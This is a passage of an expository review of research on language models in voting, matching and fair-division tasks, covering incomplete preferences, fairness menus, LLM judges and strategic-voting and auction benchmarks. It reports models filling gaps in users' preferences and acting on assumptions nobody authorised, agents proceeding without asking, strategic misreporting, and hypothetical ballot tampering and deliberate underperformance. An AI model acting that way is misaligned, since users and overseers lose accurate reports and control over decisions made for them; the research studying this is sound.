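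Efficient algorithms can find an outcome of each kind or show that none exists. Hosseini and colleagues asked the models to do the same for 30 feasible and 30 infeasible problems of each type and size. The standard prompt defined the condition and allowed an empty answer if no solution existed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the strongest model and the open one on problems with 10 and 30 people (per side, in the matching problems).

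| Condition and size | GPT-5.2, feasible | GPT-5.2, infeasible | OSS-120B, feasible | OSS-120B, infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict core, 10 | 100 | 80 | 3 | 0 |
| Strict core, 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Strongly stable, 10 | 97 | 63 | 23 | 87 |
| Strongly stable, 30 | 23 | 57 | 0 | 97 |
| Super stable, 10 | 87 | 67 | 3 | 87 |
| Super stable, 30 | 0 | 97 | 0 | 97 |

Claude solved none of the feasible problems. Gemini solved 70% of the smaller ones for strong stability, 23% for super stability and 17% for the strict core, but none of the larger ones.

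In one correct answer about the strict core with 10 people, GPT-5.2 showed that a group would block any allocation that didn't give a certain house to one person. It then showed that the same was true for a second person and the same house. Two people can't both have the house, so the strict core is empty. Of GPT-5.2's 21 misses on infeasible matching problems of this size across the two conditions, 18 were timeouts.

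The scores of 97% at the bottom of the table mean much less, because OSS-120B returned no usable matching for any of the *feasible* super-stability problems of that size, and GPT-5.2 returned none for 93% of them. A model that gives up on nearly every problem will be right about nearly all the infeasible ones. Hosseini and colleagues recognise this bias in the other models, but they suggest that GPT-5.2 rose from 67% to 97% because larger problems contain more constraints, which makes contradictions easier to find by reasoning. They add that all of its impossibility claims on these problems were correct, but any such claim about an infeasible problem has the right conclusion, whatever the argument for it. The results on the feasible problems make giving up the more likely explanation.

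Feedback also helps less when a model gives up. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B which groups or pairs blocked an answer and allowed up to two more attempts, house-swapping results improved substantially. Matching results hardly changed, because the models had mostly returned no matching to correct.

### Writing the assumption into a program

Letting the models write and run code removed the errors caused by long lists, but it didn't help with undetermined bundle comparisons, which the models got wrong every time.

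This can happen when a short program replaces each dish with its rank, giving 1 and 4 for pizza and tacos and 2 and 3 for sushi and ramen, and then compares the two sorted lists. Python compares lists by their first entries and moves on only if those are equal, so the program picks pizza and tacos. It runs without errors, but it applies the best-item rule. A correct version would try to pair the bundles off in both directions and, if both attempts fail, return a third result saying that the ranking doesn't settle the matter. That takes only a few more lines, but the models left them out and wrote their assumption into the program.

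For whole outcomes, by contrast, the programs often checked whether they had found a solution and returned nothing if they hadn't. With code, GPT-5.2 solved 9 of 10 feasible and 7 of 10 infeasible house-swapping problems with 30 people, compared with 10% and 0% for the strict core without code. With 10 people, its programs could fall back on trying all 10! = 3,628,800 allocations. With 30 people there are about 2.7 × 10³² allocations, so the programs mostly broke ties at random and tested each result until one worked. This method can find a solution but can't prove that none exists. With 50 people, GPT-5.2 got all 10 feasible house-swapping problems right but only 3 of the 10 infeasible ones, because most runs hit the 20-minute limit.

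GPT-5.2 did worse on super-stable matching with 50 people a side. It left a step out of a known efficient algorithm, so its programs reported that no solution existed even when one did. This is an ordinary failure of competence that a correct implementation would fix. The bundle program has no such bug, but it solves a different problem from the one the user posed.

### Missing the gap or filling it anyway

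A model that silently completes someone's preferences may lack the competence to detect that the question is open, or it may detect this and have a disposition to answer anyway. Hosseini and colleagues leave the cause undecided, since inputs and outputs alone can't show which of these is happening. Their results still give some indication, which differs by type of question.

For bundles, the competence reading is stronger than it first looks. A model could answer every determined question correctly without understanding bundle comparison, because whenever one bundle wins item by item, the best-item rule picks it too. A model that used only that rule would score 100% on the determined questions and 0% on the undetermined ones, which is close to the actual results. The perfect scores therefore don't rule out low ability, although Hosseini and colleagues take them to do so.

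Warnings also failed to help models tell which questions had an answer. When the prompt cautioned that preferences may not entail an answer, GPT-5.2 rose from 0% to 80% on undetermined bundles but fell from 100% to 43% on determined ones. The fall suggests that the model could not reliably tell the two apart, and was not merely too eager to answer. Worked examples helped more, but the improvement did not carry over to a different type of problem. On questions about an item missing from the list, Claude scored 97% after seeing examples of that problem and 0% after seeing examples about bundles.

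OSS-120B is a partial exception. After worked examples about bundles, it scored 97% on determined and 83% on undetermined bundle questions. So it could distinguish the two quite well, although the examples may have taught it this skill rather than revealed one it already had.

The partial-order questions give more direct evidence of a disposition, because some answers named a winner after acknowledging that no chain of preferences supported one. This happened in 40% of the answers in which Gemini named a winner without such a chain, and in 13% of Claude's.

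GPT-5.2 did something similar with infeasible problems. It never declared a problem impossible in 180 attempts without explicit permission to return an empty answer, but with permission it did so correctly in 80% of the smaller strict-core problems. So it could produce the argument for impossibility, but tended not to unless the prompt explicitly allowed an empty answer.

Research on mathematics problems with missing information suggests the same. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) told five small open reasoning models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main test. The researchers then interrupted failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. The models now correctly declined in more than half of the cases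 where they had originally repeated themselves until they ran out of space.

By the end of the reasoning, most of the simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity could tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. The models don't necessarily use information that a classifier can extract. However, monitoring this signal and nudging the model to abstain raised abstention rates to between 61% and 78%, while performance on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points. This suggests more strongly that the models could already recognize unanswerable problems.

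Training may be responsible for this tendency. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on many kinds of unanswerable questions and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Such training is unlikely to have made models less able to notice a missing number. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline in small open reasoning models compared with versions that lacked this training. The reasoning models identified the missing information within roughly the first quarter of their reasoning and then continued reasoning.

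Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, which Hosseini and colleagues didn't do. The 83 participants recognised unanswerable questions better than any of the reasoning models did, though less reliably than they recognised answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples of both kinds and only had to mark each question as answerable or not. Nobody seems to have tested people on the bundle questions, and many might well pick the pizza and tacos without much thought.

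Models are also reluctant to abstain when there is nothing to calculate. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), models chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. They rarely expressed indecision, even when they could opt for a coin flip, while human subjects did so more often. Training on a small number of human decisions made the models express indecision more often but didn't fully match the human pattern. A poor grasp of partial orders can't explain this reluctance, but holding a firm moral view isn't an error of logic. The study therefore supports the idea that models are generally ready to commit, but does little to explain why they miss incomparable bundles.

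The bundle failures seem to come mainly from a lack of competence, with OSS-120B as a possible exception. GPT-5.2's failures on the smaller infeasible problems come from disposition, because it could prove them impossible but did so only when invited to. The partial-order errors come from both, even within one model. A single "abstention score" would combine all three kinds of failure, although better reasoning might fix the bundle failures without changing how GPT-5.2 handles infeasible problems.

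The word "completing" can mislead, because it suggests that a full set of preferences already exists and the model only has to guess it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes users whose preferences are incomplete at first and take shape through an assistant's questions, examples and explanations. If the diner has never compared pizza and tacos with sushi and ramen, there is no hidden answer for a better reasoner to find. An assistant that picks for her can't be right about her preference, though she may be happy with the meal.

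Newer systems also fill gaps. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) reports on three research agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, that search the web and write long reports. The researchers removed details from users' requests, such as the time period or the criteria for a comparison, and graded the reports against the original requests. The reports met the users' needs less well. The agents had difficulty detecting missing details, and often went ahead without asking even when they detected them. Their citations still supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources would not reveal the problem to a user.

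Hosseini and colleagues warn that an assistant built on such models may take actions that the user never authorised and present them as what the user wanted. This does little harm with a dinner order, but they also worry about platforms that combine many people's views, where a confident result could imply a consensus that the data don't contain. In the nine-ballot election, for example, suppose the three C voters list only C, although their full ranking would be C, B, A. An assistant that completes their ballots alphabetically, as Gemini sometimes completed short lists, records C, A, B instead. A, the C voters' last choice, then wins the Borda count with 11 points against 8 each for B and C. The voters' real rankings would have elected B.

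## Choosing among valid outcomes: how tests separate goals from calculation

To observe a model's disposition, researchers offer it several outcomes, each right by a different standard, and ask it to pick one. The choice shows which standard the model prioritises, provided the model can tell which option meets which standard. A question with one right answer can't show this, because a model that knows the answer has no other valid option to choose.

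Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, designed a small problem for this purpose. Two people, here called Lena and Omar, divide three goods, here a clock, a desk and a lamp. Each good is worth a certain number of points to each person.

| | Clock | Desk | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Omar | 35 | 40 | 25 |

The menu has five divisions. A good that neither person receives goes to waste, which the rules allow.

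| Lena gets | Omar gets | Worth to Lena, Omar | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Desk | 45, 40 | Envy-free: neither would rather have the other's share |
| Lamp | Clock | 35, 35 | Equal |
| Clock | Desk, lamp | 45, 65 | Maximin: the worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Clock, lamp | Desk | 80, 40 | Highest total |
| Clock, desk | Lamp | 65, 25 | None of these |

Lena and Omar would both do better under the first division, so a model that works this out and still picks the second has put equality above the interests of everyone involved.

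The menu works because each standard favors a different option. If the equal division also had the highest total, nobody could tell which of the two properties led the model to choose it. Hosseini and colleagues made this separation a formal requirement in their 2026 study of GPT-5.2 and three other models. Their program draws random rankings, works out the best outcome under each standard, and keeps the rankings only if all these outcomes differ and none meets two standards at once. Each menu also contains one or two spoiled options, made by swapping one or two assignments in the standard algorithm's result.

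Taken literally, this requirement is too strong for some of their standards. One standard is to minimize the total of the ranks, where a first choice counts as 1, a second choice as 2 and so on. An allocation with the lowest total is always Pareto optimal, because any change that helped somebody and hurt nobody would lower the total. Every strongly stable matching is also weakly stable. In the main text, they claim non-overlapping standards only "in many cases", which is safer.

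### Equal divisions, made and chosen

Khanna's example of an apparent inclination without the matching ability comes from his study with Hosseini. They gave four models from 2024 ten problems that Herreiner and Puppe had given to human subjects in 2007, repeating each problem 100 times. The prompt asked for the fairest allocation and said there were no right or wrong answers. The models answered in free text, and a second prompt extracted the final allocation, so that a required format wouldn't influence the choice.

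The table shows the percentage of responses that met each standard, and one response can meet several. "Equal" means the smallest possible gap between the best-off and worst-off person.

| | Equal | Envy-free | Maximin | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30.7 | 43.8 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 40.9 | 33.3 | 24.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.7 | 51.1 | 24.1 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.5 | 25.8 | 13.6 | 36.2 |
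| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.9 | 38.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |

Comparisons along a row can mislead. One problem has 28 envy-free allocations and only one equal allocation, so a random choice would be envy-free far more often than equal. Comparisons down a column are safer, and they show people chose equality about four times as often as the models did.

In one problem, GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on the form of the task. Three people divide three goods and 5 units of money. One way of assigning the goods gives them shares worth 45, 40 and 45, and giving the money to the second person then makes all three equal. About 55% of people proposed this division. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its responses when asked for the fairest allocation, and in 37% when told to give everyone the same value. When it only had to pick from a menu, it chose the equal division more than 60% of the time.

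The contrast is sharper in a problem with six goods. Each good can go to one of three people or to nobody, so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible allocations. When told to equalise, GPT-4o found an equal allocation in 3% of attempts and Claude in none, yet both picked one from a menu more than 80% of the time. A model has to search for an equal allocation when there is no menu, but it can recognise one on a menu by adding up the three people's shares.

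Averaged over four problems, GPT-4o followed the instruction to equalise 17% of the time, Claude 5%, Llama 2% and Gemini 1%. When instructed to maximise the total, with one of the four problems changed, the models succeeded on average between 48% (GPT-4o) and 95% (Claude) of the time. A model can maximise the total in a single pass through the goods by giving each one to the person who values it most. The models' explanations show that they usually handed out goods one at a time in roughly this way, even when looking for a fair allocation. That procedure often yields a high total, sometimes an envy-free allocation and rarely an equal one.

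So GPT-4o and Claude seem to produce few equal divisions more because they can't work them out than because they favor other divisions. Gemini and Llama rarely produced equal divisions when told to, but unlike GPT-4o and Claude, they also picked them from menus less than 2% of the time. Better arithmetic alone would probably not make them divide things equally unless asked.

Hosseini and Khanna also offered menus without any equal division. In one, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 across the options. GPT-4o picked the smallest gap in 89% of responses and Claude in 73%, while Gemini picked the largest in 93%. The option with the largest gap also had by far the highest total, 157 against 120 for the runner-up, so Gemini probably picked it for the total rather than the inequality. In a second menu, three of the five options shared the highest total. Gemini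 always picked one of those three, usually the one with the smallest gap.

One experiment offers some evidence about whose interests a model serves by giving it the role of one of the recipients. Taking this role made no significant difference to people's choices in the original study. In one problem, Gemini most often gave the third person 52 points as an outsider, but 97 when it took that person's place. Claude's usual share for the second person fell from 60 to 40 when it took that person's place. But the prompt for participants also asked for a proposal that the others would accept, so the wording may explain part of Claude's lower share.

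### The calculation left in a menu

A model choosing from a menu doesn't have to search for an allocation, but it still has to do some arithmetic, because the options in these menus listed only who got which goods. With three people, checking for equality means valuing three shares, and the same three values give the total. Checking for envy takes nine valuations, because every share has to be valued from every person's point of view. GPT-4o and Claude favoured equality and Gemini favoured the highest total, so all three favoured a standard that requires only three valuations.

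That could be a coincidence, but the picks changed when Hosseini and Khanna did the arithmetic for the models by listing what each option was worth to each person and explaining which standards it met. GPT-4o's and Claude's most frequent picks then met the maximin standard in four of the five problems. The equal division meets that standard in only two of the five, so each model's most frequent pick was no longer the equal division in at least two problems. Llama's picks instead moved towards equality in four of the five.

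Hosseini and Khanna suspect that the models were responding to words like "maximin" and "equitable" in the explanations. The missing arithmetic may have shaped the first picks, or the added words may have shaped the later ones. In either case, the first picks didn't express a settled priority. The picks also shifted when the menu stated how many people had chosen each option, and the order of the options and other features of question format can matter too.

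Another result weakens the case that GPT-4o and Claude prioritize equality. The researchers showed the models a worked example that went through the possible standards, then asked for the fairest allocation in a new problem without giving them options to choose from. When the equal division was also maximin, Claude produced it 44% of the time and GPT-4o 28%. When it wasn't, Claude never produced it and GPT-4o did so 3% of the time. Either the second problem was much harder, or the models were aiming for maximin and the equal division happened to satisfy it in the first.

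### When nobody states a goal

The 2026 study asked models from 2025 to choose without giving them a standard to aim for. One version of the task requested an allocation or a matching, and the other offered a menu and asked which option the model preferred most.

When they had to construct an outcome, the models mostly tried to use the standard algorithm for the type of problem. For two-sided matching, this is deferred acceptance. For goods that nobody owns yet, it is serial dictatorship, in which people choose in turn. For houses that already have owners, it is top trading cycles, in which everyone points to the owner of their favourite house. Whenever this forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest repeat the process. The models often named the right algorithm but failed to carry it out, particularly with 30 people.

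The same models behaved differently when they chose from a menu. In the allocation problems, they picked the outcome with the lowest sum of ranks far more often than the one the standard algorithm produces. In matching problems, they favoured weakly stable matchings even when the menu contained one that met a stronger condition.

The two approaches can give people different results. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cem are choosing desks. Ann and Ben both rank the window desk first, the corner desk second and the door desk third. Cem ranks the corner first, the window second and the door third. If they choose in turn, Ann takes the window, Ben the corner and Cem the door, for a rank total of 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. If Ben and Cem swap desks, the total falls to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. An assistant that behaved like these models would tend to give Cem the door desk if asked to assign the desks, but give it to Ben if asked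 to choose between the two plans.

Hosseini and colleagues see a "utilitarian bias" here that extends the one found in earlier work on allocation. A less flattering explanation is that the models do whatever is easiest. Choosing in turn takes one step per person, whereas finding the lowest total of ranks requires a more elaborate algorithm. On a menu, however, the total of ranks is a simple sum. To check whether an allocation of houses is in the core, a model has to rule out objections from groups of owners, and ten owners can form 1,023 groups. (There are shortcuts, but they take some skill.)

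Two other results fit this explanation. When ten people had to share goods that nobody owned, some models tried for an outcome such as the lowest total even without a menu, but with 30 people they mostly went back to letting people choose in turn. In Hosseini and Khanna's problems, which give numerical values instead of rankings, the highest total is the easiest outcome to construct, and all four models defaulted to it when the prompt asked for "an allocation" or the "most desirable" one instead of the fairest. A fixed concern for total welfare would explain the results with numerical values, but not why models given rankings behaved differently when constructing an outcome than when choosing one from a menu.

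### Reading the aim from the explanation

A model's choice alone doesn't show whether the model achieved its goal. A model might aim for the equal division, add up the shares incorrectly and choose a different division. Hosseini and colleagues therefore tried to infer each model's goal from the text of its response.

The researchers gave this task to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge. It read the question and the response and chose from eleven possible aims, such as strong stability, the lowest total of ranks or "some other notion". They instructed it not to work out any solutions and to rely only on what the response explicitly mentioned or described. If the response mentioned several aims, the judge had to name the one with first priority. The researchers then compared this aim with the label of the chosen option.

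The two often differed, and the mismatch was larger when people's rankings had ties or gaps than when they were strict and complete. With gaps, models tended to choose an outcome that gave as many people as possible something they had ranked, whatever aim their explanation suggested. With ties, they often confused weaker and stronger versions of the same condition.

GPT-4o made a mistake of this sort in the earlier fairness study. Its response gave a maximin allocation as the goal and assigned three people one good each, worth 47, 48 and 20 to them. It then assigned the remaining good to the person "with lower total value", but named the first person instead of the third. The final values were 52, 48 and 20. If the third person had received the good, they would have been 47, 48 and 43. The allocation alone suggests that GPT-4o gives no weight to inequality, but the explanation suggests that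 it was trying to help the worst-off person and failed to find the smallest of three numbers.

These inferences depend first on how reliably the judge labels responses. Hosseini and colleagues had two other judge models label a subset of the responses and measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa among the three judges was 0.82. One of the researchers also labelled 36 responses by hand, and kappa with the original judge was 0.86. The other two judges agreed with the researcher somewhat less, at 0.72 and 0.76.

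Most of that disagreement concerned house allocation with incomplete rankings. Some explanations implied that everyone should get a house. The original judge and the researcher took this as an aim to place as many people as possible, but the other two judges didn't, so Hosseini and colleagues report this case separately. The disagreement is awkward because incomplete rankings are one of the two conditions in which the mismatch was largest.

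A similar judge labelled the method a model used to construct an outcome, with lower agreement (a kappa of 0.64). All three judges gave the same label to about 95% of the explanations about the strict core and super stability, but to only 43% of those about strong stability. In those cases, the model sometimes gave a valid argument that wasn't the textbook one, and the judges treated it inconsistently.

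The scoring may also overstate the mismatch. Suppose a model's explanation gives Pareto optimality as the goal, and the model picks the option labelled as having the lowest total of ranks. That option is Pareto optimal, so it meets the stated goal, but the response counts as a mismatch because the labels differ. Also, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B don't show their internal reasoning, so the researchers asked them for a brief account of their approach after the answer. That account may be a justification that had little to do with the choice.

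Even so, part of the gap is probably real and caused by poor checking. When the question named a standard and asked for the option that met it, the models still often chose wrongly, and nearly all their errors fell on the weaker version of the condition. If a model can't tell a strongly stable matching from a weakly stable one when asked, it is unlikely to do better when pursuing one unprompted. These mismatches look more like failures of competence than signs of a hidden goal.

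### Tests with less to calculate

Some researchers design separate tests for ability and tendency from the start. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes benchmarks, which measure economic capabilities, from "litmus tests", which measure how a model behaves in economic choices "beyond capability" and have no passing score. Fish and colleagues can generate harder benchmark tasks as models improve, but a test of tendency is better kept easy, like Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' questions about propensities.

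Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put a model in charge of a long simulation in which it hands out work to recipients. The recipients are smaller language models of varying ability. If the model gives most of the work to the ablest, the return on investment is high but the recipients end up unequal. If it spreads the work around, the reverse happens. The benchmark measures equality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one recipient has everything. For amounts x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, it is

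G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Two recipients with 3 and 1 units, for example, have a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

Many of the models strongly favoured efficiency. This is better evidence of a tendency than the menus of allocations, because the easiest strategy, giving recipients work in rotation, would have led to more equality. Favouring the most able requires keeping track of who they are. Shi and colleagues also found that a model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it did as an allocator. Any overall ranking of allocators, however, depends on how much output one would give up for equality, which the simulation can't determine.

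In the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, models chose between two patients, which required almost no calculation. The models prioritized the patients' attributes very differently from people and expressed less indecision. Poor arithmetic can't explain the difference in priorities. Fine-tuning on a few examples often brought their choices closer to people's, which also suggests that the problem lay in the models' priorities.

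But human answers are an uncertain target here. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of language models' decisions in healthcare, cites earlier research on kidney allocation, which found that people disagree with each other and that individuals' answers are unstable. A model that never hesitates clearly differs from people, but it is harder to say that a model has the wrong priorities when the people it should match disagree and may change their answers.

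### Multiplying two chances

If an assistant has to compute a result and then act on it, both parts have to go right:

P(faithful act) ≈ P(computes correctly) × P(acts on the result, given that it is correct).

Suppose two assistants count votes for a club. One is better at counting, and the other is more likely to report what it finds.

| | Skilled assistant | Willing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Computes correctly | 0.95 | 0.70 |
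| Acts on the result | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Faithful act | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Faithful act if it always counted correctly | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Faithful act if it always acted on the result | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Both assistants give the members the same service, but they need different fixes. A calculator would almost fix the willing assistant but would hardly help the skilled one. A benchmark that checks only the count would rank the skilled assistant far ahead.

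The formula also gives a rough test of whether a low score has these two parts. In the problem with money, GPT-4o achieved equality in 37% of attempts when told to and picked it from the menu more than 60% of the time. If it had chosen equality as often in its free responses as it did from the menu, and then calculated it as successfully as when instructed, it would have produced the equal division in at least 0.37 × 0.60, or about 22%, of those responses. The actual figure was 8%. Most likely, GPT-4o often didn't generate equality as a possible goal until a menu or an instruction mentioned it. A menu can therefore overstate how often a priority guides a model's work, even within the test.

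The formula omits wrong counts that still produce the right winner. If a third of wrong counts do, the willing assistant's chance of announcing the right winner rises to 0.765 and the skilled one's to only 0.682, because the willing assistant miscounts more often.

Multiplying the two chances can also give the wrong answer when they come from separate averages. Suppose half of an assistant's elections are easy and half are hard. It counts every easy election correctly but reports the true result in only 40% of them, because it understands the ballots well enough to tamper with them. It counts 40% of the hard elections correctly and reports those results honestly. Its averages for correct counting and honest reporting are both 0.70, which gives a product of 0.49, but it does both in only 40% of elections.

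The formula also doesn't apply until somebody has chosen a standard. For Lena and Omar, four of the five divisions are defensible, and the probability of a "faithful" division is undefined until they, or someone with authority to act for them, decide what they want from the division.

Finally, the formula gives all failures the same weight. An honest assistant's miscounts will favour A in one election and B or C in another. An assistant biased towards A may fail no more often, but nearly all its failures will help A, which does the members much more harm over many elections.

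## Strategic voting: separating the ability to misreport from the inclination

A voter can sometimes get a better result by misstating her preferences. In the nine-ballot election under plurality, A has four first places, C has three and B has two. Suppose the club breaks ties in the order C, B, A, and one of the two voters who rank B, C, A votes for C instead of B. A and C then tie with four votes each, C wins, and she gets her second choice instead of her last.

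Her vote for C is a profitable manipulation, meaning that, with all other ballots unchanged, it elects someone she truly prefers to the candidate her honest ballot would have elected. If f is the voting rule, t her honest ballot and P everyone else's ballots, a ballot q is profitable when she ranks f(q, P) above f(t, P). A model needs competence to find such a ballot, and its disposition determines whether it then casts it.

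### Almost every rule can reward a false ballot

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this temptation exists under every voting rule that picks a single winner without using chance, allows at least three options to win, and doesn't let one voter always get her way. Under any such rule, there is some set of ballots for which a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting. The theorem doesn't cover a majority vote between two options, or drawing one voter at random and electing her favourite, and neither gives anyone a reason to lie.

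The theorem guarantees only that some elections give a voter an opportunity to gain by misreporting. The table shows who could gain by acting alone in the nine-ballot election, with ties broken in the order C, B, A. Copeland's rule gives an option one point for each rival it beats one-on-one and half a point for each tie.

| Rule | Honest winner | Who can gain | False ballot | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
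| Plurality | A | A voter with B, C, A | C, B, A | C |
| Instant-runoff | C | A voter with A, B, C | B, A, C | B |
| Copeland | B | A voter with C, B, A | C, A, B | C |
| Borda | B | Nobody | – | – |

Under instant-runoff, the false ballot creates a three-way tie in first-place votes, which eliminates A and lets B beat C by 6 to 3. Under Copeland's rule, the same ballot makes A beat B, so each option wins one pairwise contest and C wins the tie-break. Under Borda, B leads by three points. A voter who moves B from second to last takes one point from B and gives one to the option she moves up, which isn't enough to change the winner.

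### A test that tries every ballot

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* builds a benchmark from such cases. The model plays one of five voters and receives its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. Besides the rules in the table, the benchmark covers approval voting, in which each voter names a set of acceptable options and the option named most often wins.

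With three to five options, a voter has at most 120 possible rankings or 32 possible approval ballots. The benchmark's oracle program tries them all and records which ones are profitable and which give the best result. For each rule and number of options, the benchmark has 20 elections with a profitable manipulation and 20 without, for a total of 600. It reports five rates:

- The *discovery rate* is the share of manipulable elections in which the model's ballot gets it a better winner.
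- The *optimal rate* is the share of those elections in which it gets the best winner available.
- The *near-miss rate* is the share of those elections in which it casts a false ballot and gains nothing.
- The *false-manipulation rate* is the share of the other elections, where nothing can be gained, in which it casts a false ballot anyway.
- The *invalid rate* is the share of all responses that aren't usable ballots.

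Two of these names are somewhat misleading. "Near miss" includes ballots that elect the voter's last choice. Under plurality, a model that puts its true favourite first but mixes up the rest counts as having attempted a manipulation, although only first places affect the result.

The paper reports no results for language models. It plans to test four models and collect 9,600 responses, but a version that cites work from July 2026 contains only baselines. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random has a discovery rate of 22% and a false-manipulation rate of 93%. Random ballots succeed in 30% of the manipulable instant-runoff elections but only 13% of the Borda ones, so a model with a discovery rate of 25% would be below chance under instant-runoff and well above it under Borda.

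### What the four framings can reveal

Each election comes with four prompts. The sincere prompt asks the model to vote according to its true preferences. The civic prompt only reminds it that honest voting is important for collective decisions. The strategic prompt tells it to get the best winner it can, and the expert prompt asks for the same from "a computational social choice expert".

A low discovery rate under one prompt could mean inability or restraint, but comparing prompts can often tell them apart:

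- If a model finds manipulations when told to win but votes honestly under the sincere and civic prompts, it has the ability and holds back. This may only show that it follows instructions.
- If it also manipulates under the civic prompt, a direct request for honesty restrains it but an appeal to civic duty doesn't.
- If it manipulates even under the sincere prompt, it is most likely misreporting against instructions. The wording leaves a little doubt, because a tactical vote also serves the voter's true preferences.
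- If it casts many false ballots when told to win but rarely gains from them, it is willing but unable, and its near-miss rate will be high.
- If it casts false ballots about equally often whether or not it can gain, it is probably guessing or misreading the rule.
- If it votes honestly under all four prompts, it may be unable to find the manipulation, unwilling to use it, or underperforming on purpose. If only the expert prompt raises the discovery rate, the ability was there and the strategic prompt failed to bring it out.

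Every prompt mentions honesty or winning, so the benchmark can't show what a model does by default. The civic prompt comes closest to a neutral prompt. Models are also told to give only a ballot, and each response is limited to 256 tokens (word fragments). A model that needs to write out several counts could fail under the strategic prompt for that reason alone.

### When lying can't help

Other studies have tested whether model agents report truthfully, but many of them use strategy-proof procedures, in which no false report gives a participant a better result than the truth, whatever the others do. Deferred acceptance, for example, is strategy-proof for the side that applies. This doesn't contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem assumes that voters may rank the possible outcomes in any order, while an applicant cares only about her own place.

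A sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid is also strategy-proof. Bidding low never reduces the price the winner pays. Suppose a painting is worth $30 to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $25. If she bids $30 or $27, she wins and pays $25. If she bids $24, she loses a painting she could have bought for less than it is worth to her.

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran this auction with four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and values from $0 to $49. All four bid too low on average, by $0.50 to $5.30. The models' most common plan was to bid just under the true value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o planned to do so about equally often whether the winner paid the first-, second- or third-highest bid.

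These bids were false reports, but they came from misunderstanding the rules. When Zhu and colleagues added a short explanation that a bid decides whether you win, not what you pay, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, though the evidence for this improvement weakens after correction for the twenty prompt changes they tested. In school matching by deferred acceptance, telling the models that a rejection only redirects an application cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs of schools from 4.2% to 0.2%.

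GPT-5 bid its exact value throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 did too, until the researchers described the same auction in terms of a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid. Its average error then rose to $8.70, mostly because it correctly derived the bidding formula for a different auction, in which winners pay their own bids. With three bidders, that formula gives a bid of two-thirds of the true value.

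The final outcome can hide such errors. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares two small models in a procedure that rewards truthful bids. Both models reached the efficient outcome in all 30 runs. The winning bid was truthful in every run for Llama 4 Scout, but in only one for Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier run made Scout look less truthful than it was because the grading program read the first number in each response as the bid instead of the last.

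### When lying pays

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared procedures that reward lying with procedures that don't. GPT-5.2, with its extended reasoning off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash played the roles of five applicants competing for five places, and every applicant knew everyone's preferences.

Under deferred acceptance, the models reported truthfully 95% of the time in two markets taken from an earlier human experiment, where people had done so about 55% of the time. When applicants chose in random order, a mechanism that is also strategy-proof, the models were truthful 99–100% of the time.

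The Boston mechanism, formerly used to assign places in the city's schools, makes each acceptance final immediately. An applicant who misses her first choice may find her second already full, so she may do better by ranking a safer choice first. The models often misreported under this mechanism, and frequently got better places when they did. Because the same models were honest where honesty was the best strategy, their 95% looks more like a good grasp of their interests than a commitment to honesty.

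The models' understanding was incomplete. Hoshino and colleagues also tested a variant of deferred acceptance that gives applicants better places but is less stable, and in which applicants can occasionally gain by lying. The models were truthful 87% of the time, compared with about 70% for people, but their lies often left them worse off. Under top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof, Gemini's rate of truthful reporting mostly fell to between 70% and 90%.

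An adviser whose interests differ from the client's faces a similar temptation. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), by the same researchers as the voting benchmark, studies this case using 39,569 messages and eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In its game, the adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends the client a message. The client wants to act on the true number, but the adviser wants the client to act on that number plus b.

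In Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's analysis, an exact figure from a biased adviser isn't credible, because the adviser would inflate it. The adviser can credibly report only which of a few intervals contains the number. With a bias of b = 0.12, there are at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1.

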